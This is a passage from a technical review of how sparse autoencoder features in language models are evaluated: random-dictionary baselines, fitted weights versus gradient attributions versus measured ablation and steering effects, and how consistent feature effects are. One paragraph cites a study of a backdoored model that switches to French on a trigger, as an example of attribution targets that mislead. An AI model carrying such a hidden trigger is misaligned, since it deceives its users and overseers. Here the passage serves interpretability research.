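| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
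|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which was much worse than an ordinary SAE at editing, and the 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs per version. Training therefore usually helps, but less than one would expect if the tests measured how well an SAE had found the model's concepts.

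### Whether the fault lies in the features or the tests

Each random version is still partly trained, which affects how strong its evidence is. The interpretability and probing tests use feature activations, which come from the encoder. An encoder can still learn to respond to real concepts when the decoder is frozen, so good scores for that version aren't very surprising. The version with a frozen encoder is a stricter comparison for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5.

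Soft-frozen decoder directions can also match concepts much more closely than random directions do. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can turn this part to any direction perpendicular to the starting point, so a soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a given concept. A random direction typically reaches only about 1/√2304, or 0.02, because the activation vectors have 2,304 entries.

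Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary, in which each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, has almost no chance of containing an exact match for an arbitrary feature. It can still contain useful partial matches, and even small adjustments to the random directions were enough for fairly good scores. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part of each direction to a length of about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

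An edit that changes nothing should still score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it leaves every other fact alone. In Llama-3-8B, one version with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and its probes were no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. Scores in the second Gemma layer also fell in a narrow range, from 0.49 to 0.51. The near-ties in these two layers are therefore weak evidence about random dictionaries, and the informative editing results come from layer 12 of Gemma. The test also trains a mask to select which features to transfer, and some of its success may come from that selection.

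The random baselines are therefore better evidence against the tests than against the features. If a dictionary with severely restricted directions can pass, passing doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. An ordinary SAE may still have found many of them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The conference abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes only that current metrics can't establish that features are meaningful, whereas an earlier abstract concluded that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The paper recommends training the three random versions alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap in scores on each test.

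*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different random baseline. It trains SAEs normally but randomises the language model. In many settings, SAEs trained on randomised Pythia models had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its SAE features must reflect patterns in the text that survive random processing. A clear label such as "dates" may describe such a pattern even if no later layer has learned to use it.

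According to a comment on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers replied on social media that they accepted this result but thought the automatic labelling procedure partly explained it. A better procedure might separate trained models from random ones, which would again mean that the test was at fault.

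SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, has further problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked how much its scores changed when only the random seed changed, whether they matched the known truth on artificial data, and whether they improved during training. Two of the tests failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable test, but it still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. The audit relied mainly on one language model and one artificial model, so the ranking of tests could differ for other models.

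### Directions that match but never activate

When the true features are known, an SAE is usually considered to have recovered one if some dictionary direction has a high cosine similarity to the true direction, ignoring sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, by independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, tests whether features that meet this criterion also have the right effects.

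Bal's test model compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers and then tries to restore them. It represents 22 of the features well and drops the other 10. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the 8 numbers, each with a dictionary of 128 features. The better SAE kept 4 features active at a time, and a deliberately poor one kept 13. For each of the 22 known features, Bal took the closest dictionary feature and ablated it on inputs where only the known feature was present. The measure of success, called specificity, was

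specificity = drop in the known feature's output / average change in the other outputs

In the first run, 17 of the 22 closest matches in the poor SAE never activated, so ablating them had no effect. Bal's abstract reports this as 77% of the features that passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, and the title of a forum post, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also calls them "recovered". The detailed results don't support that description. On average, only about a tenth of the known features passed the threshold in SAEs with this setting, and Bal identifies only one of the 17, with a similarity of 0.92, as having passed. The 77% is a share of all closest matches, including bad ones, and there is no reason to expect a bad match to activate.

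Bal later retrained both SAEs with code designed to give identical results each time. The new figures do apply to features that passed the threshold:

| | Better SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Known features with a match above 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matches above 0.90 that never activated | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median specificity | 134 | 68 |

Most matches above the threshold had specific effects, even in the poor SAE. The proportion matched in that SAE rose from about a tenth to 18 of 22, which also shows how much the results can change between training runs. On another operating system, the same code found 19 matches, 4 of them inactive.

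The five inactive matches in the table arise because a model can save space by giving two known features opposite directions, d and −d, when they are rarely present together. If an SAE covers both with one dictionary feature in direction d, that feature activates when the first known feature is present but stays at zero when the second is, because activations can't be negative. Its similarity score is still almost perfect for both. In the better SAE, the two inactive matches had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

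Forcing such a feature to a negative value produced the second known feature, with specificities of 203 and 310 in the better SAE. The feature's direction was therefore right, even though ablating it had no effect. An explanation based on ablation would give this dictionary feature a score of zero on inputs where the known feature it is supposed to represent drove the output. The ablation itself was accurate, so the error comes from matching the dictionary feature to that known feature.

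Five cases from a model with 8 hidden numbers can't establish how common this is in language models, and Bal wrote in a forum post that the original run was not a claim about SAEs in production use. Bal also tried a similar test on one layer of GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts, each defined by 8 prompts that contained it and 8 that didn't. The true directions were unknown, so Bal estimated them from the difference in average activations and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched features never activated. With so few cases, the true rate could be below 1% or above 50%.

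The seven matches that did activate also had much less specific effects than in the test model, with a median specificity of 1.63. One dictionary feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal could not determine whether that feature represents several unrelated concepts or the estimated directions were too crude to distinguish them.

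## Fitted weights compared with measured intervention effects

A dictionary feature can predict a label well, or closely match a known direction, and still have little effect on the output. The direct test of a fitted weight is to use it to predict what will happen when the feature changes, then change the feature and compare. Guo, Li and Chen did this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using three numbers for each feature:

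- the fitted weight, from a regression of the model's output on recorded activations;
- the attribution, a gradient estimate that takes one backward pass per prompt;
- the measured effect of steering or ablating the feature.

They also prove two theorems. One is about what we can learn about an intervention from recorded activations, and the other splits the gap between weight and attribution into three parts.

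### What recorded activations leave open

Suppose a researcher has recorded two prompts, with activation vectors (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the model's outputs were 1 and 3. Two possible rules for the output are

F = x₁

F = x₁ + 5(x₂ − 2)

Both rules fit the data perfectly because x₂ was 2 both times. If the researcher steers the model by adding 1 to x₂, the output stays the same under one rule and rises by 5 under the other. A rule with a weight of −5 on x₂ could also fit the data, and under it the output would fall by 5. The data therefore don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

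Guo and colleagues prove in general that if an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they never varied across the recorded prompts, nothing computed from the recorded activations and outputs can determine the size or sign of its effect. This applies to correlations, differences between class averages and regression weights. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up would not reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet would.

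Unexplored directions, along which the activations do not vary between prompts, are very common. The experiments below fit weights within groups of at most 11 prompts. The differences between 11 activation vectors span at most 10 directions, while even GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for every token. In the typical case, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside the directions spanned by the group's activation differences. Adding prompts would increase the number of directions spanned at some tokens but not at others. For example, if all the prompts begin with "The capital of", the activations on those words are the same in every prompt.

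The theorem allows the alternative model to differ from the real one by any linear function. Training may make many of these alternatives implausible, so fitted weights could still be good guesses in practice, but this would need to be tested experimentally. For an open model, the researcher can use a backward pass to get the slope in every direction, including unexplored ones, instead of guessing.

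### Three parts of the gap

Even when the data explore every direction, a fitted weight and an attribution can differ. Let H stand for the activations at all token positions, and let an edit change H by an amount Δ, which may differ between prompts. The attribution is the average over prompts of

Δ · ∇F

The regression uses much less information. Its only input is one number, S, the amount of the feature's direction in the last token's activation vector. It fits a weight β to S and predicts that the edit will change the output by β times the average change in S.

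Call the regression's prediction R and the attribution A. Guo and colleagues prove that

R − A = s + c − e

The three terms are easiest to understand as steps from one prediction to the other. Write ḡ for the average gradient over the prompts and Δ̄ for the average edit. Also let v be the change in all of H that usually accompanies the edit's change in S. This is the pattern from the earlier comparison of filters and patterns, scaled to the size of the edit. Then

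s = R − v · ḡ

c = v · ḡ − Δ̄ · ḡ

e = A − Δ̄ · ḡ

The **Stein residual**, s, arises because a regression fits one line across all the prompts, while a gradient measures the slope at each prompt. The two slopes can differ if the output curves between prompts. The residual is zero if the model is linear. It is also zero if the activations follow a normal distribution, a classical result associated with the statistician Charles Stein.

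The **omitted-variable term**, c, is a form of omitted-variable bias. It arises because other activations usually change along with S, but the edit does not change them. The omitted variables include everything at other token positions.

The **edit-gradient covariance**, e, is nonzero when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more (or less) sensitive to it. Steering adds the same amount to every prompt, so e is zero. Ablation removes a lot where the feature is strongly active and nothing where it is inactive, so e can be large.

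Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Activations | Output F | Edit | Regression predicts | Gradient predicts | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | e = −½ |

The middle row is the most relevant to SAE features. Like the two inputs in Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, the two entries of H = (X, X) are always equal, and the output F = x₂ depends only on the second. A regression on x₁ therefore fits perfectly with a weight of 1. In the data, raising x₁ by 1 goes with the pattern v = (1, 1). The edit, however, is (1, 0), and the gradient is (0, 1), so the edit has no effect. The whole gap is the omitted-variable term:

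c = (1, 1) · (0, 1) − (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1

In the bottom row, setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, so the true average effect is −½. The regression estimates this effect correctly, but the gradient does not. The theorem concerns the distance between a fitted weight and a gradient estimate, and a large distance is evidence against the weight only if the gradient estimate is accurate. Guo and colleagues therefore also intervened in real models.

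### Four models and eleven tasks

The models were GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE at one middle layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or main language, a person's birthplace or occupation, antonyms, the last letter of a word, addition and subtraction. In another task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the school. John gave a book to" with the right name. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

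Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 to measure weights, gradients and effects. They fitted each weight within groups of prompts that had the same task, answer and token length, then averaged over groups. A regression on all the prompts together would have mostly compared one answer with another, since typically 63% to 82% of a weight fitted that way came from differences between groups.

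They chose features in two ways. One was FDFI, a statistical test of how important each feature is for predicting the output, which takes correlations between features into account. It gave 756 usable pairs of a feature and a task. The other was to take the ten features with the largest fitted weights for each task, which gave 380 pairs. These are the main results for the features chosen by FDFI:

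| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature–task pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Median size of attribution, as a share of the fitted weight | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Correct sign on ablation: gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign on ablation: fitted weight | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with ablation effect: gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
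| Correlation with ablation effect: fitted weight | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

### Weights much larger than effects

The attribution in the table's second row is for steering at the last token, where the fitted weight was typically 20 to 35 times too large. Guo and colleagues measured steering effects for the features with the largest fitted weights and found that those weights were about 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient estimate matched the measured effect almost exactly for all 380 of these pairs. But the steering was so gentle that it typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. A gradient should be accurate for such a small change, so the match mainly confirms that the calculations were right.

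The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each about half the size of the fitted weight or larger. This makes sense for a regression on a single feature, because the fitted weight also includes the effects of everything else that differs between the prompts.

After the best rescaling, the largest fitted weights explained 28% of the variance in steering effects on Gemma-2-9B and 3% or less on the other three models. Rescaling therefore could not correct the weights, as it could have if they had all been too large by the same factor. In that case they would also have ranked the features correctly.

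Sampling noise contributes to the gap between fitted weights and attributions but can't explain all of it. Weights fitted to a handful of prompts are noisy, and noise alone can make them large. Guo and colleagues simulated this by assuming that each true weight equalled the attribution, so that only sampling noise made the fitted weight differ from it. In the simulations, the attribution for the FDFI features was typically 7% to 23% of the fitted weight, compared with the observed 3% to 5%. In each model, all 20,000 simulated medians were above the observed one. The gap was also about the same in groups of at least six prompts as in groups of at least three.

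Noise matters more for the signs. Among the features with the largest weights, the signs were opposite in 21% to 50% of cases, as mentioned earlier, but noise alone would have produced about 48% to 49%. A fairer test uses only the pairs where the fitted weight and the measured effect were both clearly different from zero. Of these, 22 of 80 (28%) had opposite signs among the features with the largest weights, and 27 of 141 (19%) among the FDFI features.

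The result does not seem to depend on the choice of SAE. For three of the models, Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second SAE at the same layer. With both SAEs, the typical attribution was less than 1% of the fitted weight. They excluded GPT-2 from this check because its alternative SAE reconstructed the activations too poorly.

These experiments fit one feature at a time, while a sparse linear explanation usually fits several together. A joint fit can remove omitted-variable bias due to the features it includes, so its weights might be more accurate. It would still omit the reconstruction error and any features outside the explanation, and 11 prompts are too few to fit more than a few weights reliably.

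### Features that act at other tokens

In the ablation test, Guo and colleagues set one feature to zero at every token except the first and measured the change in the output. They did this for about 43,000 prompt-feature pairs across the four models.

Among the ablations that had any effect, the fitted weight predicted the sign of the effect correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than random guessing because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. The regression uses only the last token, so when a feature isn't active there, ablating it leaves that token's activation vector unchanged and the predicted change is exactly zero. The low rate therefore doesn't show that fitted weights are usually reversed.

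Averaging over each task's prompts gives a clearer breakdown. There were 548 feature–task pairs where the attribution was large enough to matter:

| Prediction from the fitted weight | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | 217 |
| Same sign as the attribution | 217 |
| Opposite sign | 114 |

In 213 of the 217 pairs with little or no predicted change, the feature was never active at the last token. When the regression predicted a noticeable change, the change's sign agreed with the attribution about two thirds of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to show which features support an answer. Even when the signs agreed, the predicted change was typically 7 to 11 times too large.

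*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes the same problem in the task with two names. An early version of its test ablated the 100 features with the highest attributions, but only at the last token. Of these, 98 were inactive there, because the features that matter for this task mostly act on the names earlier in the sentence. The problem disappeared once the test covered those positions.

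Guo and colleagues tried to fix this by fitting each weight to the feature's average value over the whole prompt. The share of pairs where ablation left the regression's prediction unchanged fell from between 9% and 53% to at most 2%. But the weights still predicted the features' effects poorly. The predicted changes were too large, with the attribution typically 6% to 30% of the predicted change. The two also differed in sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

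Averages also hide whether a feature is active on the prompts where the model is sensitive to it. Ablating a feature that is active on only a few prompts has an effect only if the model is sensitive to it on those prompts. For 17% to 52% of the pairs, the covariance between activation and sensitivity contributed more to the attribution than the averages did. Even a perfect estimate of the model's average sensitivity would miss this contribution. In line with this, predictions from each prompt's own gradient were more accurate than predictions from the group's average gradient in all four models.

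### A prompt about Turkey

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for the language task, and these are the results of ablating two of them:

| | Feature 102779 | Feature 99439 |
|---|---|---|
| FDFI rank | 1st | 23rd |
| Size of the edit | 97 | 24 |
| Probability of "Turkish" after ablation | 0.353 | 0.403 |
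| Measured change (standard deviations) | +0.015 | +0.201 |
| Gradient prediction (standard deviations) | +0.012 | +0.224 |

Removing the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as removing feature 99439, but it barely affected the answer. The model evidently responds very little to changes along the top-ranked feature's direction. Removing feature 99439 raised the probability of the correct answer, "Turkish", so the feature had been lowering it. The gradient closely predicted both effects on the answer, and did so again for the same features on a similar prompt about Lebanon.

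This is mainly evidence against using a measure of importance to choose which feature to change. The fitted weights were less misleading. Feature 99439 had a larger weight in absolute value (−0.091) than feature 102779 (0.004), and it also had the larger effect. The sign of its weight was right too, since removing a feature with a negative weight should raise the output.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI on the task. The example shows how the methods can disagree, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

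### Choosing which features to change

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 28 model-task pairs. For each pair, they checked which methods gave the top rank to the FDFI feature with the largest steering effect. With gentle steering, attribution picked that feature in all 28 pairs, FDFI's own statistic in 4, and the fitted weight in 2. Random choice would have picked it in about 3 pairs on average.

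In another test, each method chose up to ten features using some of the prompts, and the whole set was then ablated on other prompts. Ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than ablating those chosen by fitted weight in all 28 cases. The average effect was between 0.3 and 2.2 standard deviations for the attribution sets, depending on the model, and less than 0.03 for the fitted-weight sets. Many features with large fitted weights seem to have been almost inactive on the new prompts, so removing them did very little.

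Attribution's advantage over FDFI was less clear. Attribution had the larger effect in 23 of the 28 cases, but the average difference could have been due to the choice of tasks. A larger effect is also not always more useful, since someone who wants to correct a mistake without changing anything else may prefer a feature with a small, specific effect.

Other work also finds small effects for features chosen by association. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) looks for features in GPT-2 that are active when a particular name is the right answer in the task with two names. Although the associations were very strong, ablating 15 of these features together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a stricter design that ablates three equal-sized sets of features: those that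 match a probe, those to which the output is sensitive according to the gradient, and random ones. The random set matters because removing almost any group of features may change the output a little.

### How far to trust gradient estimates

A gradient describes the model's response to a small change, and interventions are often large. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding larger and larger multiples of a feature's direction to the last token's activation vector. They measured each push in units of the feature's highest activation on the held-out prompts. For the features chosen by FDFI:

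| Push | Share of pairs where the estimate was off by more than half its size |
|---|---|
| 1 × highest activation | 4% to 24% |
| 5 × highest activation | 65% to 74% |

At the lower strength, the sign was still right for at least about 95% of the pairs, and attribution identified the feature with the largest effect in 16 of the 28 cases. At the higher strength, it did so in only 5, not much better than chance. Even at the higher strength, fitted weights were further from the measured effect than the gradient estimate was for at least 95% of the pairs.

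Adding up gradient estimates for several features can also give the wrong sign. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten features. The summed estimates were +0.18 and +0.32 standard deviations, while the measured changes were −0.14 and −0.07. The estimates for the two individual features they tested on this prompt were close to the measured effects, so the error appeared only when many features changed at once.

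Even for single ablations, the sizes were less reliable than the signs. In the two Gemma models, the gradient's correlation with the measured effect was only about 0.6. Some of the numbers in a signed list of features are therefore likely to be far from the measured effects, although the format makes them easy to read as amounts.

Zhang and Wang also found large errors in other parts of language models. Across 14 model-task combinations, the gradient estimate's average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They propose a reliability score that compares the estimated curvature term with the gradient estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold on this score caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of the flagged estimates did not have errors that large. The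 score is therefore more useful for deciding which effects to measure directly than for rejecting estimates.

### A second check on Pythia-410M

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) provides an independent check with a different model and SAE. Picozzi ablated 57 features of a TopK SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, one at a time, in 303 ablations total. For each feature, he had used separate texts to predict which output tokens' probabilities it would change, and in which direction.

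The size of the gradient attribution had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on the chosen tokens. This is strong evidence that gradients can rank features by how much they affect a chosen output. But a rank correlation doesn't test whether the attributions match the effects in size, and the result comes from one layer of a small model.

Attribution was much worse at predicting how specific an effect was. Picozzi measured specificity as the share of the total change in next-token probabilities that fell on the chosen tokens. This share had a rank correlation of only 0.506 with attribution. A feature can get a high attribution because it strongly affects the chosen tokens, even if it also affects thousands of others.

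Predicting specificity requires an estimate of the total change. An ordinary gradient can't supply one. The standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero. Its slope at that point is therefore zero in every direction, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* points out, and a gradient estimate would be zero for every feature. Picozzi used the curvature instead:

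total change ≈ ½ Δhᵀ G Δh

Here Δh is the change the ablation makes to the activation vector, and G is a matrix that describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured total change. Squaring the predicted effect on the chosen tokens and dividing by ΔhᵀGΔh gave a score that had a rank correlation of 0.935 with specificity.

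The feature's activation alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the total change. Activation hardly predicted ablation effects in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, but those measured a different quantity, the effect on the difference between two particular logits. A strongly active feature makes up a large part of the activation vector, so removing it usually disturbs the output in some way, whether or not it affects the answer the researcher is trying to explain.

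The choice of output can mislead even when the gradient estimate is accurate. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model continue in French when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The attributions explain the difference between the logits for French and English words. In late layers, a feature can correctly get a high attribution for helping to produce French words, although changing it does not control the backdoor. Someone looking for the cause of the switch would need to find what responds to the trigger.

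## What happens when single features are removed or amplified

A gradient often predicts the effect of ablating a feature on a particular prompt. People who read a list of features usually want something more general. If "strong praise" adds 1.6 to the score of one film review, they expect it to raise the scores of other favourable reviews too. This expectation is reasonable only if the feature has a similar effect wherever it is active.

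### The same feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed the same feature on up to 64 prompts where it was active and recorded how the logit of every possible next token changed. The changes on one prompt form a vector, Δ, with one entry per token. To compare prompts, they used the average cosine similarity between these vectors:

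C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of prompts

If C is close to 1, removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same proportions every time, though the amounts may differ. C is near 0 when the effects are unrelated, and opposite effects lower it further. Ablation always subtracts a multiple of the same direction inside the model, so any difference in the direction of the logit changes arises in the later layers.

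When a feature's effects had no common direction, Hoang and colleagues looked for looser patterns, checking whether the effects pointed both ways along one line, fell into a few clusters, or varied in only a few dimensions.

The researchers used one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. One group of features came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. In the copying task, for example, the prompt is a string of random words followed by the start of the same string, and the model has to supply the next word. In another task, the model has to apply made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The researchers kept the features that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts. This gave 239 features, counting a feature once for each task in which it qualified.

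Only 3 of the 239 had one consistent direction. Another 3 had effects that varied in a few dimensions, 74 had scattered effects, and 159 fitted none of these patterns.

The other group came from the causal editing test with cities and countries, in which an automatic search picks the features to edit. These are the results for features with a measurable effect on at least eight prompts:

| SAE | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Some other low-dimensional pattern |
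|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |

The factual features were more orderly than the copying features, but even in the TopK SAE only about 1% had a single direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely on one prompt and shift the model towards Spanish on another.

The search may also have picked many features that have little to do with countries. In the ReLU SAE it chose 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on this test. The 5 in 7,715 is therefore a poor estimate of the share of true "country" features that behave consistently.

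### How a feature can matter without having a fixed effect

Some of these features strongly affect the model's answers. In one task, each prompt assigns made-up labels to groups of words and asks for the right label. Hoang and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing nine features of the TopK SAE together at the last token lowered accuracy to 18.4%. For comparison, they removed 20 randomly chosen sets of nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly, and accuracy averaged 93.6%.

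They repeated this for four tasks and three SAEs. The chosen features always lowered accuracy more than the random ones did, but the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different outputs. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word, which is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Removing the feature might have these effects:

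| Prompt | Change in the logit for "apple" | Change in the logit for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is "apple" | −2 | 0 |
| The answer is "car" | 0 | −2 |

The vectors (−2, 0) and (0, −2) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. But the correct answer's logit falls by 2 on both prompts, which could easily be enough to make the model answer incorrectly. The feature contributes +2 on both prompts if the score is the logit of the correct answer, but +2 on one and 0 on the other if the score is the logit for "apple".

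The way the researchers chose the copying features makes this pattern likely. A feature that only promoted "apple" would rarely be active on 90% of prompts with many different answers. The rate of 3 in 239 therefore applies to features with a general function, and could be much higher for other kinds.

The measure C can also be low when a feature's effect on one answer is perfectly consistent. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers one logit by 1, and also changes other logits by a vector of length 2 that points in an unrelated direction each time. The cosine similarity between two prompts is then

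1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

An explanation of a single logit could still rely on the sign and size of a feature's contribution to it. Hoang and colleagues found that most of the features they tested have no single fixed effect on the whole output, but their results don't show how often a feature's contribution to a particular answer changes sign.

The joint ablation shows that the nine features matter as a group, but some of them may do nothing, and others may be able to replace one another.

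### Consistency when amplifying a feature

Amplifying features raises the same question. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, using prompts where each feature was strongly active, weakly active or inactive.

Duan added the same amount of the feature's direction on every prompt. Setting the feature to a fixed value instead can falsely suggest that its effect reverses between prompts. For example, setting it to 5 raises it on a prompt where it was 2 and lowers it on one where it was 8, so the output would move in opposite directions even if the model were linear.

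For each feature, Duan measured how consistent the change in the logits was and how many features in a later layer changed as a side effect. Duan could partly predict both from statistics that don't require steering, such as how crowded the directions around the feature are, and then used the predictions to choose new features and tested them on new text. In GPT-2 small, the features with the best predictions were more consistent and had fewer side effects relative to their effect on the output. In Pythia-70M they were only reliably more consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B they had fewer side effects but were not reliably more consistent, and in Gemma-2-2B the benefit was weaker and limited to side effects.

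The most useful statistics also differed between models, so a researcher who wants features with consistent effects will probably have to test this separately for each model and SAE.

### Features that respond to a single token

A feature that responds to one word should be easy to test, because its label is clear and the logit to measure is obvious. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in six models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. For the ablation tests, they chose features whose direction was much closer to one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) than to any other token's.

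They removed each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and averaged the change in the logit of its token. For comparison, they removed features of similar strength that were not specific to one token. The token's logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 layers, counting a layer once for each SAE tested on it:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token kept a similar rank |
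|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The last column comes from a second measurement, in which Cho and colleagues applied the model's final step directly to the activations at the SAE's layer, ranked all tokens by the resulting logits, and checked whether the feature's token stayed within twice its original rank. For example, a token that started in 40th place could fall to 80th and still pass.

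These features usually affect their token in the expected direction. For 88.3% of 2,872 features in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the feature lowered the token's logit on average. Some features may still have the opposite effect in particular passages.

Most of the effects were also small. Features for ordinary nouns lowered the logit by an average of 0.063, and only 13% changed it by more than 0.1. Features for numbers and digits lowered it by an average of 0.522, and 58% changed it by more than 0.1.

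The choice of logit limits what the test can show. A language model predicts the next token, so at the word "cat", the logit for "cat" reflects how likely the word is to appear again immediately. A feature for "cat" could have a much larger effect on the logits of words that normally follow "cat", such as "food", and this test would miss that effect.

In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered its token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Across the Gemma models, removing an early feature disturbed the later layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing a late one. This fits the earlier finding that direct contributions are easiest to interpret in late layers.

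### Whether the effect depends on the SAE

With the Llama Scope SAEs, removing a token's feature hardly changed the token's rank, which suggests that other parts of the activation vector also represented the token. In their abstract, Cho and colleagues describe the contrast with Gemma Scope as a difference on the same base model. But in their detailed results, the Llama Scope SAEs are for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the others are for Gemma models, so the contrast could come from the language models rather than the SAEs.

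Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features for the same token from two SAEs trained on the same Gemma model. Features from the BatchTopK SAE had larger effects on later layers than those from the Gemma Scope SAE, and a slightly larger effect on the token's final rank.

This doesn't seem to be caused by how the SAEs choose their active features. BatchTopK makes features compete, while Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU thresholds, but when Cho and colleagues compared 142 features from SAEs that differed only in this respect, the features with thresholds had the larger effects. The cause may be the training data, the dictionary size or some other training choice.

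Two explanations of the same output can give different numbers for the same word because they use different SAEs, even if both measure the effects correctly. Someone who switches SAEs should repeat the ablations instead of reusing the old results.

### Effects predicted from the weights

Liu and Deng's ablations showed earlier that a feature whose weights favour a coherent group of tokens can strongly affect those tokens. Such a feature had a larger effect than another feature active at the same position in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. They recorded the absolute size of the change on one prompt per feature, so the test does not show the direction of the change or whether it is consistent across prompts.

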